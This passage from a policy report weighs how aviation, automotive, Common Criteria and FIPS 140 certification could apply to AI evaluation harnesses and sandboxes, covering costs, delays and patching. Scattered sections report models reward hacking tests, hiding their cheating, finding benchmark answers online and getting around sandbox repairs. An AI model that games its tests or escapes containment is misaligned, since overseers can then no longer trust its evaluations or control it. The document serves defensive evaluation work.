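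| | Detection 1 (high) | Detection 2 (medium) | Detection 3 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact 1** | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| **Impact 2** | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

The name is confusing, because a higher level means that the tool needs more scrutiny. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification.

A manufacturer can therefore avoid qualifying a tool by adding a check after it. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, applied this to 37 tools for writing car software. At first, 11 needed qualification. After the developers added checks, many as simple as having a person read a log file, only one did. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Most of the researchers work for Validas, which makes software for this kind of analysis, so they had an interest in a good result, but the method is easy to follow and the example is real.

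### Applying the rule to a harness

A harness used only for testing cannot give a model the ability to hack, but it can fail to reveal that ability. Aviation rules would therefore class it as a level 5 tool, or level 4 if a low score lets the developer skip other protections for a highly critical system. If the developer applied the strongest safeguards regardless of the score, the harness would need no qualification, because no safety decision would depend on it.

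A faulty harness can also put a fault into the model itself if the developer uses the harness in training. The scores then serve as rewards, so the model can learn to cheat a weak scorer. CAISI notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding models that learned during training to pass tests without doing the work. Aviation examines tools most strictly when they can put a fault into the product.

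The car industry's second question, whether a later step would catch the error, is more useful here because the answer depends on the fault.

| Fault | Error in the score | Check that could catch it | Confidence in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tool | Too low | Read the failed runs | Fairly high, if someone reads them |
| Impossible task | Too low | Run a known solution | High |
| Budget too small | Too low | Repeat with larger budgets | Medium, as the score may still be rising at the largest |
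| Setting recognised as a test | Usually too low | Ask models to tell test transcripts from real ones | Low, as this doesn't show whether they acted on it |
| Answer within reach | Too high | Read the successful runs | Fairly high |
| Weak scorer | Too high | Run an agent that does nothing; read the successful runs | Medium |

Several rows include reading transcripts, and there is good evidence that it works. By reading them, Kapoor and colleagues found that the official example agent for τ-bench had been given real test questions among its worked examples, and they discarded the agent's results. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in how models used their tools. But CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour and that reading everything by hand may take too long, so it recommends using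 AI models to help.

AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning, so asking the model under test cannot replace other checks.

Testers also have more reason to look for errors that raise a score than for errors that lower it. When a score is surprisingly high, they have reason to read the successful runs. A low score on a dangerous capability is good news for the developer, and there may be thousands of failed runs with nothing obviously wrong in them. If nobody looks for faults that lower the score, each of those faults gets a detection rating of 3, and the harness needs the fullest qualification. Running known solutions and reading a sample of failures would improve the rating with little effort, much like the log checks in the car example.

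### Whether a general certificate can cover validity

The same harness can produce scores that are valid for one conclusion but not another, which is a serious objection to certifying harnesses at all. OpenAI's guidance recommends different setups depending on whether the tester wants to find the most a model can do, compare two models fairly, or measure how well safeguards resist attack. GPT-5.5, for instance, does better on long hacking tasks when the harness condenses earlier work so that the model can keep using it. A shared harness without that feature may be fair for comparing models but still understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

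*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), drawing on measurement theory, likewise treats validity as a set of separate threats rather than a single property. The results of Souly and colleagues illustrate this. Their simulation passed for real when the task was everyday programming but not when it was sabotage, so examining the simulation alone could not have established that it was realistic.

The tool standards largely reflect this point. In aviation, a tool is qualified only for use on a specific system. According to Slotosch and colleagues, some older standards called for a statement, often a certificate, that a tool was fit for use, whereas ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to assess each tool in the process where they use it. A certificate that called a harness valid without specifying the system or process would be less rigorous than either approach.

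But many of the faults above, such as a scorer that passes an agent for doing nothing or test files that the model can overwrite, would spoil any conclusion. An examiner can look for such faults without knowing what the tester hopes to show, and designers can rule some of them out from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark that follows the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, keeps its test data away from the working agent and has a separate agent calculate the score.

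In aviation, many vendors sell a tool with evidence for its qualification, and the user has to show that the evidence fits their own project. Harness certification could divide the work in a similar way. A laboratory could examine the scorer, the known solutions, the logs and the protection of the answers, and the tester would still have to justify the choice of tasks, the budget and the realism of the setting each time. This certificate would cover less than a regulator might want, but the laboratory's checks would have caught the faults in τ-bench, SWE-Lancer and CVE-Bench.

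The comparison with aviation is imperfect because AI models, unlike flight software, sometimes look for ways to fool their test tools. CAISI's search covered a dozen models on Cybench and found that only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable ones, had succeeded by finding answers online. A scorer that works correctly on today's models may therefore fail on next year's, even if its code has not changed.

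## How Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify a product

The aviation and car rules require a company that uses a tool to show that the tool is fit for the company's own project. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor takes a product to an accredited laboratory, a government body reviews the laboratory's work, and one certificate serves every customer. Common Criteria covers almost any kind of IT product and lets the vendor state what the product protects. FIPS 140 covers only cryptographic modules, and the government sets the requirements.

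Vendors seek certification largely to sell to governments. In the US, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs Common Criteria. Its *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* sets out the US rule for systems that hold classified information or support intelligence work. Commercial security products bought for these systems must comply with NIAP's programme, and with FIPS 140 where it applies.

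### Common Criteria step by step

An office printer is a good example, because it stores what people print and scan and sits on the company network. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a list from a Swedish testing laboratory, includes two Kyocera models, the TASKalfa MZ10500ci and MZ9500ci. Kyocera is both the developer and the sponsor, the party that requests and supports the examination. (Common Criteria calls the examination an "evaluation".)

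The vendor starts by writing a Security Target. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), from the laboratory atsec, describes it as the basis for agreement between developer and examiner on the product's exact security properties and the scope of the examination. The Security Target begins by defining the security problem: the things that need protecting, the threats to them, any rules the customer's organisation imposes, and assumptions about where and how people will use the product. For a printer, one threat might be a colleague opening somebody else's stored scan, and one assumption might be that the administrators are honest.

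The vendor then divides the solution between the product and its surroundings. It translates the product's share into functional requirements from the standard's catalogue, such as a requirement that users log in. The Security Target has to argue two things:

- a product that meets these requirements does its share of the work
- the product and its surroundings, if both do their share, counter all the threats

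The laboratory checks the argument, but it tests only the product's share.

The vendor also chooses what is evaluated. This Target of Evaluation can be a whole product, part of one, or several together. The examples in Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) range from the cryptographic part of a single chip to a local network with all its terminals and servers, so an entire AI evaluation environment could in principle be a Target of Evaluation. The certificate covers one configuration, or a few whose differences do not affect security. Everything outside the Target of Evaluation belongs to the "operational environment", which the laboratory does not examine.

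The laboratory also accepts the assumptions without testing them. One of the standard's examples is that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network, and elsewhere it lists the internet as an example of such a network. That assumption turned out to be false in Irregular's environment. If the Security Target had assumed there was no open connection, a laboratory could have examined Irregular's software thoroughly and certified it correctly without ever noticing the connection.

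Examiners guard against this by reviewing the Security Target before they rely on it, which helps them catch assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product. Customers can also check their own surroundings, such as by buying a certified firewall and configuring it as the Security Target requires. But under the standard, examiners take the security problem itself as given. They don't assess how the vendor arrived at its list of threats, even though, according to Common Criteria, the usefulness of the result depends strongly on that list. The list can include computer processes as well as human attackers, so a vendor could name the model under test as the attacker.

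Next the vendor hires a laboratory. In the US, the vendor can choose any accredited laboratory and negotiate the price, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO. The US had ten accredited laboratories at the time. The laboratory can examine the product after it is finished or while it is being developed. The Swedish certification body, FMV, calls the second option concurrent evaluation.

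At EAL2, the level Kyocera chose, the developer gives the laboratory a description of the product's interfaces, a basic design, the user guidance, its own test results, and evidence of how it tracks versions and delivers the product securely. The laboratory reads these documents, repeats a sample of the developer's tests and runs some of its own. It then searches public sources and the design for weaknesses and tries to exploit any it finds. According to GAO, one benefit of the process is that it uncovers flaws, which vendors can then fix.

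The laboratory sends its verdict and reasons to the national certification body, which oversees the work. In the US this is NIAP, run by the National Security Agency. The body reviews the results, publishes a report and issues the certificate.

The certificate means that the product met its own stated claims. GAO reports that, according to the US committee that sets the purchasing policy, being on the list of certified products does not by itself mean that a product is secure. Young writes in *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of university lecture slides, that by issuing a certificate, a government states its belief that the laboratory conducted the examination properly.

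Common Criteria's subject matter also only partly suits evaluation environments. In a draft of the standard's newest edition, ISO (2024) describes its purpose as protecting assets from unauthorised disclosure, modification or loss of use. Containment fits that description reasonably well, since a model that escapes may steal or damage something. Measurement validity fits badly, because a scorer can give credit to an agent that has done nothing without any asset being stolen, altered or disabled. The draft allows other uses of the standard but does not claim that it will work for them.

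### What each assurance level adds

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, each giving more assurance than the one below. The levels differ partly in how strong an attacker the product must resist. The standard grades attackers by attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs.

| Level | What the examination adds | Attack potential |
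|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Tests against a basic description of the interfaces; a search for publicly known weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL2, structurally tested | A full Security Target, a basic design and the developer's test results; the laboratory's own analysis of weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | More complete testing; security controls where the developer builds the product | Basic |
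| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A modular design and source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Design documents in a notation with strict rules; well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy; a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A mathematical description of the high-level design; the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | High |

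A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 examination at little expense and without the developer's help, but EAL2 and above require the developer's cooperation. EAL4 is likely the highest level affordable for an existing product, because the higher levels affect how developers design the product. The sandboxes that AI companies use today would therefore probably stop at EAL4 unless somebody rebuilt them. EAL7 is practical only for products with a few tightly focused security functions, and an evaluation environment with a package store, a harness and several networks is too broad to qualify.

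The levels don't specify which protections a product must have. The vendor chooses those in the Security Target. If Kyocera took the same printer from EAL2 to EAL4, the laboratory would see the source code and attack the printer harder, but the printer would not need any new security features. The level also reveals little about the vendor's claims. For example, Combitech's list includes the two Kyocera printers twice, both times at EAL2 with the same addition, but only one entry follows a standard set of requirements for office printers.

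A higher EAL means a more thorough examination, but it is also some evidence that the protections the vendor has claimed are strong. A product whose protections are too weak will fail the attacks evaluators attempt at EAL6, however carefully its maker has documented them, and EAL6 also requires the product to have a simple internal structure. The level is not evidence about any protections the vendor left out of its claims.

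Vendors can add requirements to a level, which is called augmentation, but they cannot remove any. Kyocera added ALC_FLR.2, which covers how the developer handles reported security flaws. None of the seven levels includes flaw handling, so even an EAL7 certificate doesn't cover it unless the vendor has added it. It should probably be required for sandboxes, because users may discover a flaw while a model is exploiting it.

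The 2022 edition also introduced multi-assurance evaluation, in which the laboratory examines some parts of a product more deeply than others while applying a common minimum to the whole. This would suit an evaluation environment, where the barrier around the sandbox probably needs closer examination than the tool that displays the logs. Multi-assurance evaluation is available only under a standard set of requirements that defines the parts and the depth for each, so a vendor cannot choose the depths itself.

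Another option is a composite examination, in which the laboratory takes a component that already has a certificate as the base and examines only what the developer has built on top of it. A sandbox that runs on certified virtualisation software could perhaps be examined this way.

### Protection Profiles and why the US moved to them

A Protection Profile is a standard set of security requirements for one type of product, such as network devices or disk encryption. Government officials, vendors, laboratories and academics write these profiles together. A vendor whose Security Target follows a profile does not choose all of its own requirements, and customers can compare its product with others that follow the same profile.

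Profiles were optional when GAO reviewed the American programme in 2006. Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* says that in 2013 NIAP stopped accepting examinations based on assurance levels and began to require exact conformance to a profile. Black Box, which sells certified equipment, says NIAP wanted results that laboratories could achieve, test and repeat.

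Other accounts give two more reasons. Under the old system, vendors chose how much of a product was examined. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* argues that they typically chose a narrow scope and advertised the level without mentioning the scope, which damaged NIAP's credibility. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* gives more weight to how much examinations at the higher levels cost and how long they took. NIAP thought that quicker, cheaper examinations would attract more vendors and give government buyers more choice. Forum Systems sells security products and Corsec advises vendors on certification, so neither is neutral, but their explanations are compatible. NIAP itself advertises the profiles as faster, cheaper and more predictable.

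Exact conformance means the Security Target contains what the profile requires and nothing else. Common Criteria also has two looser forms. Under strict conformance, a vendor must meet every requirement in the profile but can add others. Under demonstrable conformance, it can offer a different solution that is at least as restrictive. Exact conformance makes certificates easy to compare, but it gives a vendor no credit for extra protection.

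Profiles also come with specific instructions for the laboratory. Under the current instructions for network devices, which Common Criteria (2025) published in November, a product fails overall if the laboratory cannot successfully complete every listed activity. In rare cases the laboratory may change or skip an activity, but only if the certification body agrees and the report records it.

Some examiners disliked this approach from the beginning. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) complained that officials seemed to want profiles specific enough to program the laboratories. Drawing on its writer's 30 years in IT security, it called an examination that amounts to a checklist worthless because it puts form above content. Laboratories earn their money from expert judgement, so they stand to lose from checklists. But the complaint has some merit, since a skilled examiner with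 time to explore might have found one of the flaws in OpenAI's package store that no checklist could have named. "Worthless" is still too strong, because one line on a checklist would probably have caught the open connection at Irregular.

A scheme that accepts only exact conformance also cannot certify a type of product until someone has written a profile for it. NIAP has a profile for virtualisation software, which performs some of a sandbox's functions, but an evaluation environment's scorer, credentials and shared services would need new requirements.

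### Recognition abroad and the EU's scheme

The last step is recognition by other countries. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member governments accept certain certificates from one another, so a vendor does not need to repeat the examination in each market. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records 36 members by August 2025. Some members issue certificates (18 did in March 2023), and the rest only accept them.

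Members recognise each other's certificates only within limits. Young's slides describe an older version of the arrangement that went up to EAL4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity authority, BSI, explains that the current version dates from 2014. It covers certificates that follow an internationally agreed "collaborative" Protection Profile. For other certificates, it covers only requirements up to EAL2, plus flaw handling. Kyocera's certificate falls within these limits. Combitech's list also has a login product from OpenText at EAL3, and members need not recognise the part of that examination that goes beyond EAL2.

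In 2012 atsec inferred that some governments no longer trusted one another's certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. If so, governments might also not accept one another's high-level certificates for evaluation environments. Governments may trust a foreign laboratory to follow a list of tests, but a deep examination depends on the examiner's judgement, which is harder to check from abroad.

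The UK stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, although it still recognises those of other members. Its National Cyber Security Centre thought examining individual products mattered less than it used to, and cited limited demand from British customers and developers.

The EU has built its own scheme, the EUCC, on top of Common Criteria. It has applied since February 2025 and replaces an older recognition agreement among European governments. A certificate from one EU country is valid in all of them. EUCC has two grades, based on how hard the laboratory looked for weaknesses. "Substantial" corresponds to the search for weaknesses at EAL1 to EAL3, and "high" to the search at EAL4 and above. Private certification bodies can issue certificates at the substantial grade, but the high grade needs the national authority's involvement. The holder of a certificate must watch for new vulnerabilities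 and deal with them, a requirement that covers some of what Kyocera added voluntarily. The authorities can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder doesn't comply.

The details are in "state-of-the-art documents", which the European Commission adds to the regulation after a group of national authorities has endorsed them. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) describes an early set of changes, including new rules for accrediting laboratories and certification bodies. *Formal methods* (2025), a later document from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, deals with the mathematical model that EAL6 and EAL7 require. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria normally requires this model to cover all of the product's security functions.

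Keeping such a standard up to date is a lot of work. Common Criteria's *Publications* makes the latest corrections to the 2022 edition mandatory. In March 2026, the Common Criteria Users Forum complained to the international committee in charge of the standard that these corrections ran to 263 pages (CCUF, 2026). ISO has since published new editions of several parts, including the one with the assurance levels (ISO, 2026). The 2024 draft of the new introductory part mostly tidied up terms and corrected errors, so the basic procedure is unlikely to change. The forum's letter also mentions planned standards for examining AI functions in products and for applying attack potential to deep learning, but both treat AI as the thing being examined rather than as an attacker inside it.

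### How FIPS 140 works

Common Criteria has no criteria for judging how good a cryptographic algorithm is. Under the ISO draft, schemes that need such a judgement must arrange it separately. In the US, NIST, the government's standards institute, approves the algorithms, and FIPS 140 covers the modules that implement them. US federal agencies must use validated modules (the scheme's term for certified) when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. The current version, FIPS 140-3, dates from 2019 and takes most of its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790.

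The vendor first draws a boundary around the cryptographic module, which can be hardware, software or a mixture. For a web browser, the module might be just the software library that encrypts the traffic, and the certificate would not cover the rest of the browser. The vendor describes the module in a public document called a security policy, which lists its functions, the people who may use them, and the settings that keep it in its approved mode. A customer who runs the same library with other settings may not be using the validated module.

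To test the module's algorithms, a NIST server next sends the laboratory or vendor a set of inputs, such as keys and messages. The module processes them, and the server compares the module's outputs with the correct ones. An algorithm implementation that passes gets its own certificate, which the module needs before its certification can continue. The module's source of random numbers, which it uses to generate keys, needs a separate review because even a correct algorithm gives no protection if the keys are predictable.

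These tests are easy to repeat and their results are hard to dispute, because NIST already knows which answers are acceptable for each input. The same method would suit parts of a harness. An examiner could give a scorer a few hundred submissions whose correct marks are already known, including an empty one, and compare the scorer's marks with the correct ones.

The laboratory then examines the module as a whole in eleven areas, including its interfaces, user authentication, physical security, key handling, and the tests the module runs on itself before it encrypts anything. Each area gets a level from 1 to 4. The rules for physical security and authentication, for example, change from one level to the next.

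| Level | Physical security of a hardware module | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | By role, such as administrator |
| 3 | A strong case, and keys that the module erases when someone opens a cover | By individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to break in from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | By identity, with more than one factor |

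A FIPS 140 module at level 3 has protections that a level 1 module lacks, whereas a Common Criteria product at EAL3 has been examined more thoroughly than one at EAL1. People who know one scheme can easily misread the other, so a grade for evaluation environments would have to make clear whether it measures protections or the thoroughness of the examination.

The module's overall level is the lowest it achieved in any applicable area, and the certificate also lists areas with a different level. Excellent physical security therefore can't make up for weak authentication. The same rule would suit separate grades for containment and measurement. Software that runs on an ordinary operating system cannot get above level 2, however well written, because the module does not control the computer underneath. Most harnesses don't control the computer they run on either.

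As with Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. The laboratory follows a published list of what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do for each requirement. The tester mostly checks the module against fixed requirements and, unlike in Common Criteria, does no open-ended search for weaknesses. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers send the laboratory questions and issue the certificate once they are satisfied. The certificate names the module's version and the platforms on which the laboratory tested it.

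A newly certified module normally stays on the active list for five years, then moves to the historical list. Agencies should not buy historical modules for new systems, but they may keep using them in existing systems if they have assessed the risk. A module can also become historical early, for instance when NIST withdraws its approval of an algorithm. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to the historical list in September 2026. If the programme revokes a certificate, agencies can no longer rely on the module at all.

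The historical list is useful because it distinguishes between ruling out new uses of a product and requiring current users to stop immediately. An AI company might need that distinction if its sandbox's certificate expired while it was testing a new model.

Since June 2019, Common Criteria certificates have moved from the main international list to an archive after five years, unless the vendor has extended them.

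| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the laboratory examines** | The Target of Evaluation, against a Security Target that the vendor writes, often following a Protection Profile | The cryptographic module inside its boundary, against requirements that the government sets |
| **Who examines and who reviews** | An accredited laboratory, then a certification body, usually a government one | An accredited laboratory, then NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
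| **Who pays** | The sponsor, usually the vendor | The vendor, which pays the laboratory and a fee to NIST |
| **What the certificate means** | This version, in this configuration, met its stated claims at this assurance level or under this profile | This version, on the tested platforms and in its approved mode, met the requirements for this level |
| **What ends it** | Five years without an extension, or withdrawal by the certification body | Expiry, usually after five years; a change in the rules; or revocation |

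## What certification costs, how long it takes and what happens when the product changes

A vendor pays the laboratory and sometimes the government body that reviews the laboratory's work. Its staff also spend time on documents and repairs, which quoted prices can leave out. For evaluation environments, delay is probably a bigger problem than cost, because the software could change many times before anyone certifies it.

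### What the vendor pays for

The price of a Common Criteria examination depends on the laboratory and the assurance level, and higher levels generally cost more and take longer. In a 2006 review, GAO reported that vendors tended to add to the work by including features in the Security Target that government buyers might not need. It also reported that a product's design affected the cost, because a laboratory may be able to examine less of a product if a few components carry out all its security functions. A sandbox that sends all its traffic through one small gateway should therefore cost less to examine than one with network rules scattered across many machines.

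Vendors do much of their work before the laboratory can start testing. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents. Vendors that kept their documents up to date could get later products certified faster and more cheaply. An AI company that built its sandbox quickly for internal use might have few of these documents, so its first certificate would be the most expensive.

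Vendors and laboratories also measure the duration differently. A vendor counts from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while a laboratory counts from signing the contract to finishing the tests. Daniel Kent of Cisco, quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006), thought the process should take no more than six months but said that 10 to 18 was common. A year later Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told GCN, a trade publication on government IT, that he would accept a process that cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but not one that cost millions of dollars. Paller was a critic of the scheme and gave no breakdown, so "millions" is better read as a complaint than as an estimate.

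ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives more recent figures for FIPS 140. It estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost $200,000 or more and take 18 to 30 months. The cost includes NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants, but apparently not the vendor's own engineers. The algorithm tests that come first can cost another $100,000 or more, including internal preparation, even though NIST charges nothing for them. These are an analyst firm's round numbers, and at least one vendor took longer. UD Info (2026), which makes storage drives, described its September 2026 certificate as the end of a three-year effort.

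A company that trains leading AI models could easily afford a few hundred thousand dollars, but a small testing firm might not be able to. Both would find it hard to wait 30 months.

### The queue for FIPS 140

After the laboratory finishes, the module waits for government review. *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports figures that David Hawes, who manages NIST's side of the validation programme, gave at a meeting in early 2026. The backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and the 30 most recent validations had taken 348 days on average. Reviewers had to work through hundreds of pages of technical documents, some in unsearchable PDFs.

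The change from FIPS 140-2 to 140-3 made the delays worse. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, the programme began accepting modules under the new version in 2022, but by February 2024 only 19 had completed review. On 21 February the programme announced that it would give interim validations to modules submitted before January 2024. An interim certificate lasts two years instead of five. The laboratory atsec says it also gives less assurance, because the reviewers examined the submission less rigorously.

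Two modules that reached the final stage in mid-2026 had spent most of their time on NIST's public list waiting for review. An Amazon module was on the list for 377 days, 329 of them before its review began, according to a *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that tracks each module's status. The review and the exchange of comments took the other 48 days. An Intel module waited 250 of its 341 days, according to a separate *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

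The queue for a first review seems to have shortened since then. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 had 181 modules, and only 13 of those it displayed were waiting for a review to start. Nine of the 13 had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. ABI Research's figure of almost two years before a review can begin therefore looks out of date. About 50 other modules were waiting for their laboratories to answer reviewers' comments, so the government was not responsible for all of the remaining delay.

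A vendor can still wait months after the laboratory has finished. SafeLogic, which sells certified encryption software, submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). The module was still in the comment stage on 30 November, 195 days later.

Staffing could slow the programme again. The NIST laboratory that houses it lost about 89 people in a year, leaving 289, though Hawes said the backlog had shrunk "in spite of the loss". In March 2026, NIST's *Pause in Acceptance of Accreditation Applications for NVLAP CST LAP* (2026) stopped new testing laboratories from applying for accreditation because the programme lacked the resources to assess them.

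Common Criteria had similar staffing trouble twenty years earlier. GAO found that in one year NIAP had lost about ten of the people who check laboratories' work, and that replacements took 12 to 24 months to train. The number of products under examination had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006. A scheme for evaluation environments would need people who understand both computer security and AI testing, who would probably be even harder to hire.

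### The end of FIPS 140-2

The last FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026, which ruled them out for new federal sales (Gervis, 2025, *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*). The deadline left buyers with fewer modules to choose from. In December, Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page (2016), last reviewed in November 2026, reports more than 5,000 modules validated since the programme began and more than 1,000 still active, though the active count may predate the deadline.

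Buyers who needed the newest algorithms had far fewer options. Only 23 of Hurst's 854 records covered either of two algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, although web browsers were already using such methods. Eight certificates covered software for one of the two, which is used for digital signatures. Six of those eight dated from November, so an agency that wanted certified software for these signatures had very few choices for several weeks after the deadline.

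### What a patch does to a certificate

A certificate covers one exact version of a product, so 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) calls a validation a snapshot. If the vendor then fixes a flaw, even by changing a single line, the result is a new version that the certificate doesn't cover, because nobody has checked whether the fix broke something else. The certificate still applies to the old version, which has the flaw.

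Moving unchanged software to a different computer can cause a similar problem. Hurst explains that a certified module is outside the tested configuration when it runs on an operating system the laboratory did not test, even if the programme's rules permit the move. Adding that system to the certificate requires another submission.

Common Criteria has a procedure for updates called assurance maintenance. In the US version, as GAO described it in 2006, a vendor could request a new examination of the whole product or a check of only the changes. For the shorter check, the vendor had to submit a plan for maintaining the product and a report on what it would maintain. The shorter check saves work if someone can show that a change affects only one part of the product. That would be hard to show for an evaluation environment where, for instance, a new package store gives every run another possible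 route to the internet.

The procedure did not keep the list of certified products up to date. Of 18 US agencies that had bought certified products, 10 told GAO that products on the list were not the latest versions, and 7 could not find the products they needed. In 2007, GCN reported that buyers often had to choose between a certified product that was obsolete or needed an update and a current but uncertified one.

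One remedy was to start the examination earlier. GAO met a vendor that began before releasing its product. But Audrey Dale, then NIAP's director, told GCN that the programme wanted finished products.

### OpenSSL's certified and repaired versions

OpenSSL is a free software library that many programs use to encrypt their traffic. Its developers put the functions that need a FIPS 140 certificate into a separate module, so the certificate does not have to cover the whole library.

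The first certificate covered OpenSSL 3.0.0. By the time Tom.III asked about it on OpenSSL's mailing list, the current release was 3.0.7, and it was unclear whether any of the repairs since 3.0.0 affected the certified module. The next release, 3.0.8, fixed two flaws in the module, one of which leaked information about RSA encryption through the time the calculations took. OpenSSL (2023) announced in May that it had updated the certificate to cover 3.0.8.

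The problem returned with version 3.1.2, the first to get a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The certificate expires in March 2030, so NIST probably issued it in March 2025. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists five flaws in the certified module that became known after the release of 3.1.2. Three have CVE numbers from 2023 or 2024, so they were probably public before NIST issued the certificate. OpenSSL offers users of the certified version a workaround for each of the five.

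| Flaw in the certified module | OpenSSL's workaround |
|---|---|
| The time taken to create an ECDSA digital signature leaks information | Don't create such signatures where an attacker can be running in the same data centre |
| Checking a very large key can take a long time (two flaws) | Reject keys that are too large before checking them |
| One RSA method may leak leftover contents of memory | Check the other party's public key first |
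| One form of key exchange checks the other party's key incompletely | Compare the two parties' parameters first |

Most of these workarounds are easy to program. The first is hard for cloud customers to follow because they don't know who else is using the building. The fix was ready before OpenSSL 3.5 came out in April 2025, but OpenSSL had no certificate for a version with the fix until November 2026. For at least 19 months, its users had to choose between a certified module with a known leak and a fixed one without a certificate.

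The narrow boundary kept this problem from being much worse. Of the 69 flaws OpenSSL listed between the release of 3.1.2 and September 2026, 64 did not affect the 3.1.2 module, so users could fix them by updating the rest of the library. *OpenSSL and PQC/FIPS support* (Chidambaram, 2026) describes a plan to do this by combining a 3.5 library with the 3.1.2 module. The same approach could work for an evaluation environment, with a small certified gateway and a harness that can change freely around it, but the certificate would not cover the harness.

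Developers are also issuing fixes more often. OpenSSL's list includes 9 flaws with CVE numbers from 2024, 14 from 2025 and 41 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. If other software follows the same pattern, certified versions will go out of date sooner, even if certification takes no longer.

### How many releases fit into one certification

OpenSSL 3.5 came out in April 2025. The laboratory had finished by October, when the project submitted version 3.5.4 for government review (OpenSSL, 2025). The certificate followed 13 months later and covers version 3.5.9, so OpenSSL evidently changed the version during the review. The releases in between had repaired two of the five flaws in the table, which made the certified version much less out of date than it could have been.

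Judging by the version numbers, OpenSSL issued nine updates to 3.5 in those 19 months and started two newer series, 3.6 and 4.0. Other developers also keep several versions in the certification process at once. Hurst's December list shows Amazon's AWS-LC 4 as certified, and AWS-LC 5 was already under review in October. NIST's list had four entries for Google's BoringCrypto module.

Evaluation software would face the same problem. The table shows how many releases would come out during one certification if it took 348 days (NIST's average) or 19 months (OpenSSL's time).

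| Time between releases | Releases in 348 days | Releases in 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50 | 83 |
| Two weeks | 25 | 41 |
| One month | 11 | 19 |
| Three months | 4 | 6 |

A framework updated every two weeks would be about 25 versions ahead of its certificate by the time the certificate arrived. An examiner could skip changes that don't affect security, such as a new colour scheme for the log viewer, but even a small change can matter a great deal. For example, the February 2026 update to the Google DeepMind hacking tasks in Inspect Evals changed how the scorer treats a fault in the sandbox.

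The models under test change quickly too. The incidents in Irregular's environment involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and, by late July, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. That is at least three models from one company in about seven months, or about eight in 19 months at the same rate. A new model may be a stronger attacker than the laboratory assumed, so an evaluation environment's certificate can become outdated even if its software has not changed. Ordinary products have this problem too, because human attackers also improve, but they probably do not face a new attacker every two or three months.

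Individual tests leave even less time. Irregular usually gets two or three days, so if a tester found a fault on the first day, nobody could wait for a new certificate.

OpenAI's repairs to its package store in July show why testers might want to make changes without waiting, and why that is risky. OpenAI resumed testing within two days, and agents found a way around the repairs a day later. If the original environment had been certified, the repairs would have taken it outside the certified configuration, and a full examination could have stopped the tests for a year. An independent check lasting even a few days might have caught the remaining weakness, so a scheme for evaluation environments would need a much faster procedure for urgent repairs than those Common Criteria and FIPS 140 have used.

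### Faster reviews and less scrutiny

NIST is trying to automate much of its review. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a project to make the programme faster and more efficient. The project includes staff from NIST, a testing laboratory and technology companies. NIST's *New Publication* (2026) announces a draft guide, open for comment until June 2026, on how laboratories could submit test evidence in a structured form through standard protocols. A computer could then check at least part of what staff now have to read. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* reports that laboratories and vendors have been able to try a demonstration server since 2025.

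NIST ultimately wants to cut validation to "days", although Hawes suggested this could be difficult with so few staff. Automation probably explains little of the fall in the backlog since 2020, because the guide was still a draft in 2026. The interim validations, which moved modules through the queue with less scrutiny, may explain some of the fall.

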